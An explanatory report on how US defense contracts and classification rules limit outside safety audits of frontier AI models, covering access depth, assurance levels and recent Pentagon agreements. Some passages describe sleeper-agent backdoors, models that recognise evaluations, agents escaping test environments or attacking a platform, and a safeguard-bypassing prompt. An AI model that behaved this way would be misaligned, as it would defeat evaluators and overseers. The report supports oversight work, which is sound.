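# Defense Secrecy and Outside Safety Checks on Frontier AI Models

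## What must an outsider see to check a frontier model?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build them, and outsiders learn about their safety mainly from what those companies publish. They usually publish this information in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outside scrutiny means examination by people who take direction from neither the developer nor the agency buying the model. In the United States, the same companies now hold defense contracts, employ staff with security clearances and submit models to classified government tests. As a result, government secrecy rules now cover some of the evidence about their models.

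An auditor may read in a system card that a model gives no useful help to someone designing a nuclear weapon. The auditor asks for the test questions, the model's answers and the scores. The developer replies that a government agency ran the tests and that the results are classified. The auditor can then report little more than that the developer made the claim.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, suggests that a developer may not itself hold everything an auditor would want. From April 2024, the agency's experts tried to draw dangerous nuclear information out of the company's Claude models. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reports that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive. The two sides also built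 a classifier, a filter that separates harmless nuclear questions from dangerous ones, but the NNSA had to keep some information classified during that work. According to Anthropic, the workaround was to generate hundreds of artificial test cases from example prompts that the NNSA supplied. The problem extends beyond nuclear matters. The law firm Paul Weiss expects that the benchmarks for selecting models under a June 2026 executive order may stay secret because they will be classified.

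Classified information is information the US government has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and only authorized people may receive it. A security clearance is the government's finding that a person or company may have access to such information. Access also requires need-to-know, the rule that a cleared person sees only what an assigned task requires. An auditor with a Top Secret clearance could therefore still have no right to see a particular test. Organizations apply the same rule to commercial secrets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it divides its staff into named groups with different access and uses code names for companies and test rounds.

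### Five kinds of information

How much a refusal costs the auditor depends on the claim at issue.

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An evaluator with direct access to them can train the model further or read its internal activity to test whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has it but doesn't show it. Evaluators can also compare weights to check whether the model they are testing is the one customers use. Access to the weights alone doesn't let an evaluator check the filters around the model.

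**Training methods** cover the data, how the developer filtered it and what computing power was used. These details help an outsider check claims such as "we removed detailed weapons material before training". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists useful figures, including the share of dual-use material (suited to both peaceful and harmful ends) and an estimate of how much of it the filters missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors computing records because they can reveal a large training run that the developer never mentioned.

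**Safeguards** are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to keep users from getting harmful answers. A developer may claim that they withstand attack. An evaluator who can switch them off learns what harmful answers the model can give without them. One who knows the filter thresholds can test where the filters are weakest, but the same details would help an attacker.

**Test results** support the claim that readers of a system card care about most, which is that the model falls below some danger threshold. Outsiders can confirm little from a score alone. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that replicating a result may require a near-identical model version and the original prompts and scoring rubrics, and that small wording changes can shift a model's performance. Transcripts can also show that a developer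 reported only the runs with safeguards switched on.

**Incident records** document failures in use, such as a theft, a bypassed filter or an agent that left its test environment, and how staff responded. An auditor might learn from one that a safeguard failed in practice, even after finding every pre-release test sound.

All of this can differ between versions of the same model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness," in which an accurate audit of the public product misses a riskier version elsewhere. The missed version could be an internal research model, one tuned for a particular customer or weights installed in a customer's own data center. A model adapted for a military customer would be an obvious candidate.

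### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Better black-box arrangements include a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and a way to turn the filters on and off. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and often lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further, on their own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal activations and to gradients, which measure how small internal changes would alter the output. The evaluator can also inspect the filters directly.

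Deeper access to a model helps partly for statistical reasons. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, an evaluator who can only sample its answers needs about 300,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can also read the probability the model assigns to each successive word can multiply these to calculate the likelihood of that answer directly.

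The same paper combines depth with information and time in three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a general account of what the training data covers, the developer's assertions about its own tests and a description of the filters.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and a detailed account of how the developer ran its evaluations.
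- **AL3** is white-box access with full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and a breakdown of the training data.

AL1 and AL2 assume at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 assumes more. The 20-day figure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are one interpretation of it. In practice, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and as of January 2026 none had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could already provide AL2 access.

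A backdoor is a fault that prompting alone would miss. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes 2024 research that produced "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests but misbehave when a specific condition appears. Suppose the condition is a sequence of four particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are more than six quintillion such sequences, so an evaluator who sends a million prompts will almost certainly never hit the right one. An evaluator who can inspect the model's internals does not have to guess the words, though they may still miss the fault. Charnock and colleagues judge backdoors easier to detect with this white-box access and very hard to detect without it, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset.

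A model can behave differently under test for reasons other than sabotage. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell an evaluation from real use even when it does not say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this has not distorted the results much so far.

### How much an audit can prove

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers of an evaluator's report how far to trust its conclusion. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party uses deep and secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

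| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; black-box access and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, log samples, staff interviews | The developer's tests reproduce, and it followed its release rules | Problems in unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs |
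| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | The developer kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown evasion techniques; compromised chip supply |

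AAL-1 is the highest level reached in current practice. Brundage and colleagues say its first examples include a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement and up to several million dollars a year for the highest level.

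Security clearances come up in this scheme only at AAL-4, where auditors "may require" them. That makes sense if the developer decides what auditors can see. But once a test result is classified, even an auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level, would need a clearance to check it.

### What outsiders get without any classification

Commercial confidentiality already limits most outsiders to low levels of access. The Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and weights. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under custom contracts whose terms were rarely public, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

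Anthropic and OpenAI both have some control over what outside evaluators publish. According to *Контроль замість безпеки*, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's summary of Reuters reporting from October 2026, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators but leaves them the choice of methods and the final conclusions, and OpenAI usually removes confidential material. During work on the final report about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, though the researchers involved said that the main conclusions survived. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter demanding independence, broad access and protection from retaliation. Their difficulty is that information a company regards as a trade secret often bears on risk.

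Companies have reason to be cautious, because next-word probabilities can reveal a model's architecture and an auditor who serves several developers can carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that controlled interfaces, on-site reading rooms and nondisclosure agreements can probably contain these risks. The technical tools are less mature than the legal ones. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of secure computing enclaves with Anthropic and UK AISI, but it covered only small, non-production systems.

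Government testers get more access than most outsiders. UK AISI asks for a helpful-only version of the model, safeguards it can switch on and off, the ability to fine-tune, the developer's internal results and enough time to test. Developers have voluntarily given it much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with details of the design and known vulnerabilities. But UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

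Congress has no comparable arrangement. When Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to know how people could misuse commercial chatbots, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, tested four of them without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO therefore had only the access of an ordinary user. It acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms, and its public report withholds the prompts and bypass methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Lawmakers have also lost a source of information. CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*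 (2026).

The public mostly reads summaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and severe misalignment, and gives the company's overall conclusion. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as an earlier model in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but readers cannot rerun those tasks. Some private testing also reaches the public. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the startup Gray Swan tracks 17 risk indicators and says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, though it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

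| Outsider | What they need | What they usually get in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditors | Grey-box access or deeper, internal test reports, incident files, staff interviews, months of time | Black-box access, often for days or a few weeks, under a confidential contract |
| Academics | A stable model version, next-word probabilities, fine-tuning, freedom to publish | The public product or its standard programming interface |
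| State regulators | Safety documents, incident reports and a way to check both against practice | Documents and reports that statutes such as California's SB 53 call for, without the model itself |
| Foreign institutes | Helpful-only models, switchable safeguards, internal results, several weeks | Voluntary pre-release access, sometimes deep, often short |
| Congress | Federal test results, developers' records, tests by its own experts | Answers to letters and hearings; GAO tests with user access |
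| The public | Claims with enough method to judge them, and independent confirmation | System cards, company summaries, some private trackers |

The limits in the right-hand column come from companies' choices, contracts and what statutes cover. A developer can loosen its own rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they showed their filters to the British and American testers, but it cannot loosen the rules on information that the government has classified. A defense tie therefore deprives outsiders of access they would otherwise have had, and of any access the developer was willing to grant but no longer may.

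## How can a defense tie make a company's model details secret?

A developer that trains a model with its own money owns the result, and federal officials ordinarily can't classify it. A sale to the Pentagon doesn't change that by itself. Government secrecy rules can still apply to the developer through classified information it receives or helps produce, contract terms that also cover unclassified facts, and a few statutes that apply to private work. Sometimes a company that refuses an auditor is relying on none of these. When it is relying on one, the auditor needs to know which, because they cover different information and allow different people to receive it.

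### When officials may classify information

The basic rules come from a presidential order. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, allowed classification only if four conditions hold:

- An official with written authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems.
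- The official expects unauthorized disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

The order is still in force. The July 2026 text of *§ 117.13 Classification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, directs officials to classify under it, and *Exemption 1*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes it as the current governing order.

A frontier model could fit several of the categories, since both its skill at cyberattacks and its weaknesses may bear on national security. The condition about ownership and control therefore gives commercial models most of their protection from classification. The order doesn't define "control," so its meaning is open to some argument. If the Pentagon runs a copy of a model on its own network, it presumably controls that copy and the records of its use, but it is much harder to argue that it controls the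 developer's original.

The government's position is stronger for work its own staff do at a company. The Pentagon's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) is a July memo that temporarily replaces part of the department's published purchasing rules. Under it, Pentagon employees who oversee a program at a contractor's site keep control of their work products, classified or not. Notes that a Pentagon tester took inside a lab would therefore stay under government control.

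Section 1.7 of Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. It also forbids them to classify basic research with no clear relation to national security. An agency therefore may not classify a test result merely because it makes the agency or its vendor look careless. But if the result also reveals a real vulnerability, the agency can classify it for that reason.

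The executive branch mostly enforces its own classification rules. Obama told officials not to classify information if they significantly doubted the need, but he gave nobody a right to enforce that in court. People with authorized access may challenge a classification, and officials may not retaliate against them. Someone without access can ask for a declassification review and appeal to an interagency panel, or request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the act's first exemption protects only records that are "in fact properly classified," so a court can examine the agency's reasons. Neither a review nor a records request helps an auditor who needs an answer before a model is released.

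Officials may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal an association that qualifies for classification and that the individual facts do not reveal. A government test set of published biology questions might qualify if the selection showed which steps of a weapons program the government considers hardest. A developer's own collection would not qualify unless the government owned, commissioned or controlled it.

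Need-to-know is also defined narrowly. Under Obama's order, someone in the executive branch must determine that a person requires the information to perform or assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function." Checking a system card for the public is not clearly such a function unless an agency asks for the check. The order lets agencies waive need-to-know for historical researchers, certain former senior officials, and former presidents and vice presidents, but it has no similar waiver for safety researchers. Waiting for declassification won't help much either. When an official can't set an earlier date, classification lasts 10 years by default and can last 25, and few people will still be using the model by then.

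### What a classified contract adds

Companies that do classified work are subject to the industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to *§ 117.1 Purpose* (2020), the rule protects classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. The scope provision, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers agreements, licenses and grants, as well as classified information that a contractor receives outside them. A cleared developer that attended a classified briefing on attempts to steal its weights would have to protect what it heard, even if the briefing was not part of a contract.

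The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2004.30 Security classification requirements and guidance* requires agencies to include a security clause and a contract security classification specification in any contract that requires access to classified information. The Pentagon's version of the specification is DD Form 254. The Department of Defense (2014) describes the completed form, with its attachments, as the principal authorized means of giving a contractor classification guidance. The form must identify the specific elements of information that need protection. It could settle many arguments between a developer and an auditor, but the developer may need permission to show it.

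Contractor employees have no authority to classify new information, but they must carry existing classifications into new material, a process called derivative classification. For example, someone who paraphrases a Secret report must mark the paraphrase Secret. The same duty applies to a test report that restates classified prompts. It probably also applies to a model trained on classified documents, because the order covers information in any physical form and the model may be able to reproduce what it learned.

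A company's independent work is harder for the government to classify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information to which the contractor had prior access and the government owns it at least in part, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. A contractor that thinks its information may qualify must protect it as classified and submit it to the interested agency, which has 30 days under the executive order to decide whether to classify it.

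The industrial security rule also restricts *unclassified* facts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, contractors need prior review and clearance before they publish unclassified information pertaining to a classified contract. This applies even to sales brochures and reports to stockholders. Unless the agency specifically prohibits it, a contractor may disclose the following without asking:

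- that it has received a contract, and the subject in general terms if the subject is not classified;
- the type of contract;
- the total dollar amount, unless that would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area or certain classified stocks of weapons and equipment;
- whether it will need to hire or dismiss employees;
- anything that officials have already approved for release.

A developer could therefore mention in a system card that it has a classified contract for "language models." But it would need the agency's clearance to report how often the military version gave wrong answers, even if that figure was unclassified.

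Test transcripts and incident records from classified work could be destroyed before an investigator gets permission to look for them. After a classified contract ends, the contractor may normally keep copies of government material for two years. It must then destroy all classified material it received or generated for the contract, unless the agency authorizes longer retention, has declassified the material, or has asked for its return.

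### Contract terms that cover unclassified information

The Pentagon can restrict disclosure without classifying anything. A standard clause in its purchasing rules (DFARS), *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract "or any program related to this contract" to anyone outside its organization. That includes outside auditors, even if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

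The clause allows a release in three cases: the contracting officer approves it in writing, the information is already public, or the officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental research involving no covered defense information (the sensitive unclassified information that the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause protects). A company must request approval at least 10 business days before the proposed release, but the clause sets no deadline for the reply. The company must also put a similar term in its subcontracts, so a testing firm it hired for a defense project would need permission to publish too.

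The Pentagon tells contracting officers to use this disclosure clause when a contractor will see or produce unclassified material that may be too sensitive to publish, so it does not appear in every contract. The instructions for the main cybersecurity clause expressly include purchases of commercial products and services, but those for the disclosure clause do not. A developer that sells the Pentagon its ordinary subscription may therefore have a good case for leaving the clause out. The Pentagon also buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules and would contain such a term only if both sides agreed to it.

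The clause's reach is unclear when the product is a general-purpose model. The model's error rate on a military task clearly pertains to the contract, while a safety test the company ran on its commercial model before the sale seems not to. But the phrase "any program related to this contract" is broad, so a company's lawyers may well tell it to ask before releasing the results of even that test.

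Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information whose handling and release the government restricts. The Pentagon memo's definition covers information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or possesses for the government or on its behalf. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit the controls. Commercial weights and internal test results do not become CUI just because the Pentagon is a customer. A vulnerability assessment that the developer writes for the Pentagon might become CUI, and the company would then have to restrict its own copy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors mark such documents as their contracts require.

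If a developer gives the government a trade secret, the government's copy may also be controlled unclassified information (CUI). That status limits what officials can do with the copy, but it gives the developer no new reason to refuse an auditor who asks for the original.

The cybersecurity clause requires contractors to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it and to supply any malicious software they have isolated. The government must then protect the contractor's proprietary information from unauthorized release. The Pentagon might learn that someone had stolen files from a defense project while outside evaluators learned nothing, although the reporting duty alone does not forbid the company to tell them. Contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf products do not include the clause.

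Pentagon officials can also keep secret why they rejected a supplier for a national security system. They must first find a significant supply chain risk, meaning a risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert the system. They must then determine that disclosing the information would be riskier for national security than withholding it, and notify the congressional defense committees. The public might know that the Pentagon had excluded a model without knowing why.

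### Statutes that can apply to private work

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data. It covers data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers often call this information "born secret" because it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whether or not the government owns it. It stays in the category until the government removes it. Obama's order leaves the act's rules in place. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Energy may classify Restricted Data that private parties generate.

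Whether a model's answer is Restricted Data depends on its content. If a model pieced together an unpublished detail of a warhead design from physics textbooks, the answer could be Restricted Data even though nobody at the company had ever seen a classified page. It is less clear whether the weights that produced the answer would be Restricted Data too. If they were, the developer could not lawfully keep distributing them. In the best-known precedent, from 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court decided how broadly the Atomic Energy Act applies.

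The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies inspect patent applications whose publication could harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the Commissioner of Patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Each order normally lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. Applicants can claim compensation for the damage an order causes, but they risk up to two years in prison if they willfully disclose the invention.

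This act could affect a developer only if the developer filed a patent application describing something sensitive, such as a training technique or a way to attack other models. A secrecy order would cover the invention and material information about it, but not a model's general test results. A developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets and never applies for a patent is unlikely to face an order.

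Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of systems such as power grids and ask for it to be protected. If the department accepts it as protected critical infrastructure information, officials may not release it under federal or state public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, no one can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A developer might report in this way that its model had found a weakness in power-plant software, or that a model used in a power plant had failed. Information that the department legally compels a company to provide does not qualify.

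The restrictions apply to what the developer submitted to the government. The developer can still share the same facts with an auditor, and regulators can still obtain them from the developer by other lawful means. The act therefore does not make the developer's own incident file "protected", even if the developer calls it that.

### One model, from training to a dangerous flaw

A hypothetical company trains a general-purpose model with private money. It publishes a system card but keeps the weights, filter thresholds and training recipe secret. None of these secrecy rules applies as long as the model contains no Restricted Data and the company has not filed a patent application that leads to a secrecy order. The company may show the unpublished details to an auditor, a professor or UK AISI, and if it refuses, it does so to protect trade secrets.

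Suppose a company sells the Pentagon access to its model for unclassified office work. If the contract includes the disclosure clause, the company needs the contracting officer's written approval before it tells an outsider unpublished facts about the contract, such as how many mistakes the model made when summarizing maintenance records. It may share these facts with its own employees, although further handling rules apply to any that are controlled unclassified information (CUI). Anyone may discuss the published system card, and the company should still be free to share its earlier safety tests, at least on a narrow reading of the clause. If the contract has no disclosure clause, no CUI and no other confidentiality term, the company may still choose to say nothing about the deployment for business reasons.

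The Pentagon now asks for a version of the model trained further on Secret intelligence reports, under a classified contract with a completed DD Form 254. Any transcripts that reveal the reports' contents are also classified. The Pentagon will probably treat the adapted weights as Secret too, because the model may be able to repeat the reports. The original commercial weights remain unclassified because they contain none of this material.

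The Code of Federal Regulations determines whom the company may tell:

- Its employees and subcontractors may receive the classified details if they have the right clearance and need the details for the contract.
- Another federal agency, including CAISI, may receive them only if the agency with authority over the information specifically allows it.
- A foreign person, including a UK AISI evaluator, may receive them only if the contract specifies this and that agency authorizes it in writing.
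- The public may learn only what the agency clears, apart from the basic facts about the contract that need no approval.

The cleared engineers remain bound to secrecy after they leave the company. The company can still give an auditor full access to the commercial version, but a cautious company might refuse because the auditor could ask a question that it can't answer without discussing the classified version.

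**The nuclear test.** Next, the National Nuclear Security Administration tests the commercial model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Questions and marking guides that contain weapon-design data are Restricted Data. The model's answers may also be Restricted Data if they are accurate and detailed enough, even though a commercial product wrote them. Because the agency produced the scores, it can classify them under the executive order if releasing them would cause identifiable damage, for instance by showing which questions the model answered correctly. The company may discuss Restricted Data only with people who have the proper clearance and a need to know, and the Department of Energy must authorize any release to a foreign person.

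If the government tested the model's cyber skills instead, the results might come from the classified benchmarking process that the White House ordered in June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

The company has also run its own test of the model's nuclear knowledge, using questions from public textbooks. It may publish those results unless they contain Restricted Data or an agreement with the government forbids it. Some companies would withhold them in case a reader could use them to guess the classified scores. That may be sensible, but the executive order does not require it for results that the government does not own or control and did not help produce.

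A cleared engineer on the intelligence project finds a kind of prompt that bypasses the adapted model's safeguards. She tries it on the commercial model, and it works there too.

Her report on the military version will be classified if the contract's guidance lists the system's vulnerabilities, which it probably does. It is less clear whether the prompt itself would be classified. It contains no intelligence, and it exposes a fault in the company's own product. But she discovered it while working for the government, and the agency could reasonably classify it because publishing it would show an adversary how to attack the military version. The agency could not lawfully classify it just to avoid admitting that it had bought a faulty model.

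Once the prompt is classified, the company may not give it to its customers or to an uncleared auditor. It may give the prompt to a court only with specific instructions from the agency or from the government's lawyer in the case. The company may still repair its own product, but the people who maintain the commercial filters may have no clearance, in which case the engineer can't tell them what to fix. The company could ask them to look for safeguard failures in general and hope they find this one.

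Even if the commercial team makes the discovery, the company may be unable to publish it. Information from outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information to which "the contractor" had prior access. The company had that access, although its commercial team did not. The wording of the regulation does not settle whether the company's access is enough, so an agency could argue that it is. The agency would also have to show that the government owned, produced or controlled the discovery.

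The company can contest the classification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it first asks the contracting agency for a remedy and then files a formal written challenge. After 60 days without a written answer, it can turn to the agency that supervises its security program. After 120 days without a response, it can appeal to the interagency panel. It must protect the information throughout, so customers could spend four months using a model with a fault that the company can't describe to them. In an emergency, an agency head may release classified information to uncleared people if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but the company has no right to demand it.

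Suppose instead that the agency leaves the prompt unclassified. The company still needs permission to describe the classified project on which the engineer found it. A plain warning about the commercial model seems permissible if it leaves out that project, although an agency might argue that the warning relates to the contract. Many companies would submit the warning for review or never issue it, because officials can punish even negligent disclosure of classified information, and the company could lose its access to such information and the contracts that depend on it. None of these secrecy rules penalizes a company for staying silent about an unclassified flaw, though state law may require it to report one.

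## What have defense contracts kept from the public so far?

The public has learned about the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts from short announcements, company posts, Anthropic's lawsuits and a public-records lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. The Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, has released some contract documents but blacked out much of their text.

### The 2025 awards

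On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The office did not say which versions of the models it was buying or what safety tests they had to pass.

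The procurement database HigherGov lists a maximum of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's June 2025 agreement, though that figure may instead be the sum the Pentagon initially committed. The agreement is an "other transaction" rather than an ordinary purchase. The journalist Jack Poulson complains of "crumbling public transparency" for such agreements in a piece on OpenAI's separate $3.5 million contract with U.S. Cyber Command.

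The trade outlet DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. A defense official replied by describing what the awards were for, so it is unclear whether the office had tested the models without disclosing it or had not tested them.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) gave a fuller account, based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through its suit. All four agreements had an information-sharing provision. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of future models.

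A developer may therefore have told the Pentagon about risks that are missing from its system cards. The Intercept describes the duty to forecast but none of the forecasts, so outsiders can't compare them with the system cards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the outlet that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessment.

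The Pentagon later amended the contracts to buy more. It blacked out the descriptions of the new items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### The agreements for classified networks

Valinsky (2026) reported on May 1, in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, that Claude had until recently been the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network. xAI and OpenAI both reached agreements in February to put their models there. Google's agreement surfaced in the last week of April, when an unnamed source described it to Reuters (*Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026).

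The official announcement, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, followed on May 1. It covers eight companies: the model developers OpenAI, Google and Reflection, xAI's parent company SpaceX, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. Early news stories listed seven, omitting Oracle, which issued its own statement the same day. The companies may deploy their products on networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data according to Breaking Defense (2026), and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

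The only term of use the Pentagon published was that the deployments would be for "lawful operational use". It did not disclose prices, model names, safeguards or test results. Oracle (2026) wrote "for lawful use" but otherwise closely followed the department's wording.

The Pentagon reported, as evidence of success, that 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who could not build agents on that platform in September. Perhaps other staff had tools that this official lacked. An auditor cannot learn from usage figures how often the models fail.

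Congress has also learned little about the contracts. On July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed only their lawful-use term, despite earlier requests. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, the safeguards in them and the department's internal tests comparing companies' models. She requested the answers by July 20, unclassified where practicable.

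### What OpenAI published

OpenAI appears to have disclosed more of its contract than the other companies in the May announcement. It signed on February 27 and quoted several clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clauses let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" but bar it from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

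The company's summary in the same post is broader than the quoted clause: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The clause forbids this only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI responds that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. It also says later changes in law or policy can't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The quoted text cites a specific, dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it contains no general promise that today's rules will keep applying.

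On March 2, OpenAI added two clauses against domestic surveillance. It also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither added clause mentions those agencies. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract excluded them. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but anyone with the full contract could check his claim.

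### Models built for government

Searches up to December 2026 turned up no system card or published safety test for any of the versions that the military uses.

| Model in Pentagon use | System card or safety test for that version | What is public about its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov (Anthropic) | None found | They differ from those of the civilian models |
| OpenAI's models for classified networks | None found | OpenAI runs its own filters and says it supplies no "guardrails off" models |
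| Gemini (Google) | None found | No statement found on how they differ |
| Grok (xAI) | None found | No statement found on how they differ |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | None found, though outsiders can inspect the open models | No statement found on changes for military use |
| Reflection's model | None found | No statement found |

Claude Gov is a set of models for national security users, and the Pentagon began using it through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. Its safeguards differ from those of the public Claude, according to court records in Anthropic's California lawsuit. An outsider who has tested the public Claude therefore can't assume Claude Gov would refuse the same requests.

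The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an OpenAI contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was the Pentagon's draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed to the outlet that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours and said days later that it was not the final version. The Pentagon also denied that any active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. But a separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an amendment with the same number as the disputed one.

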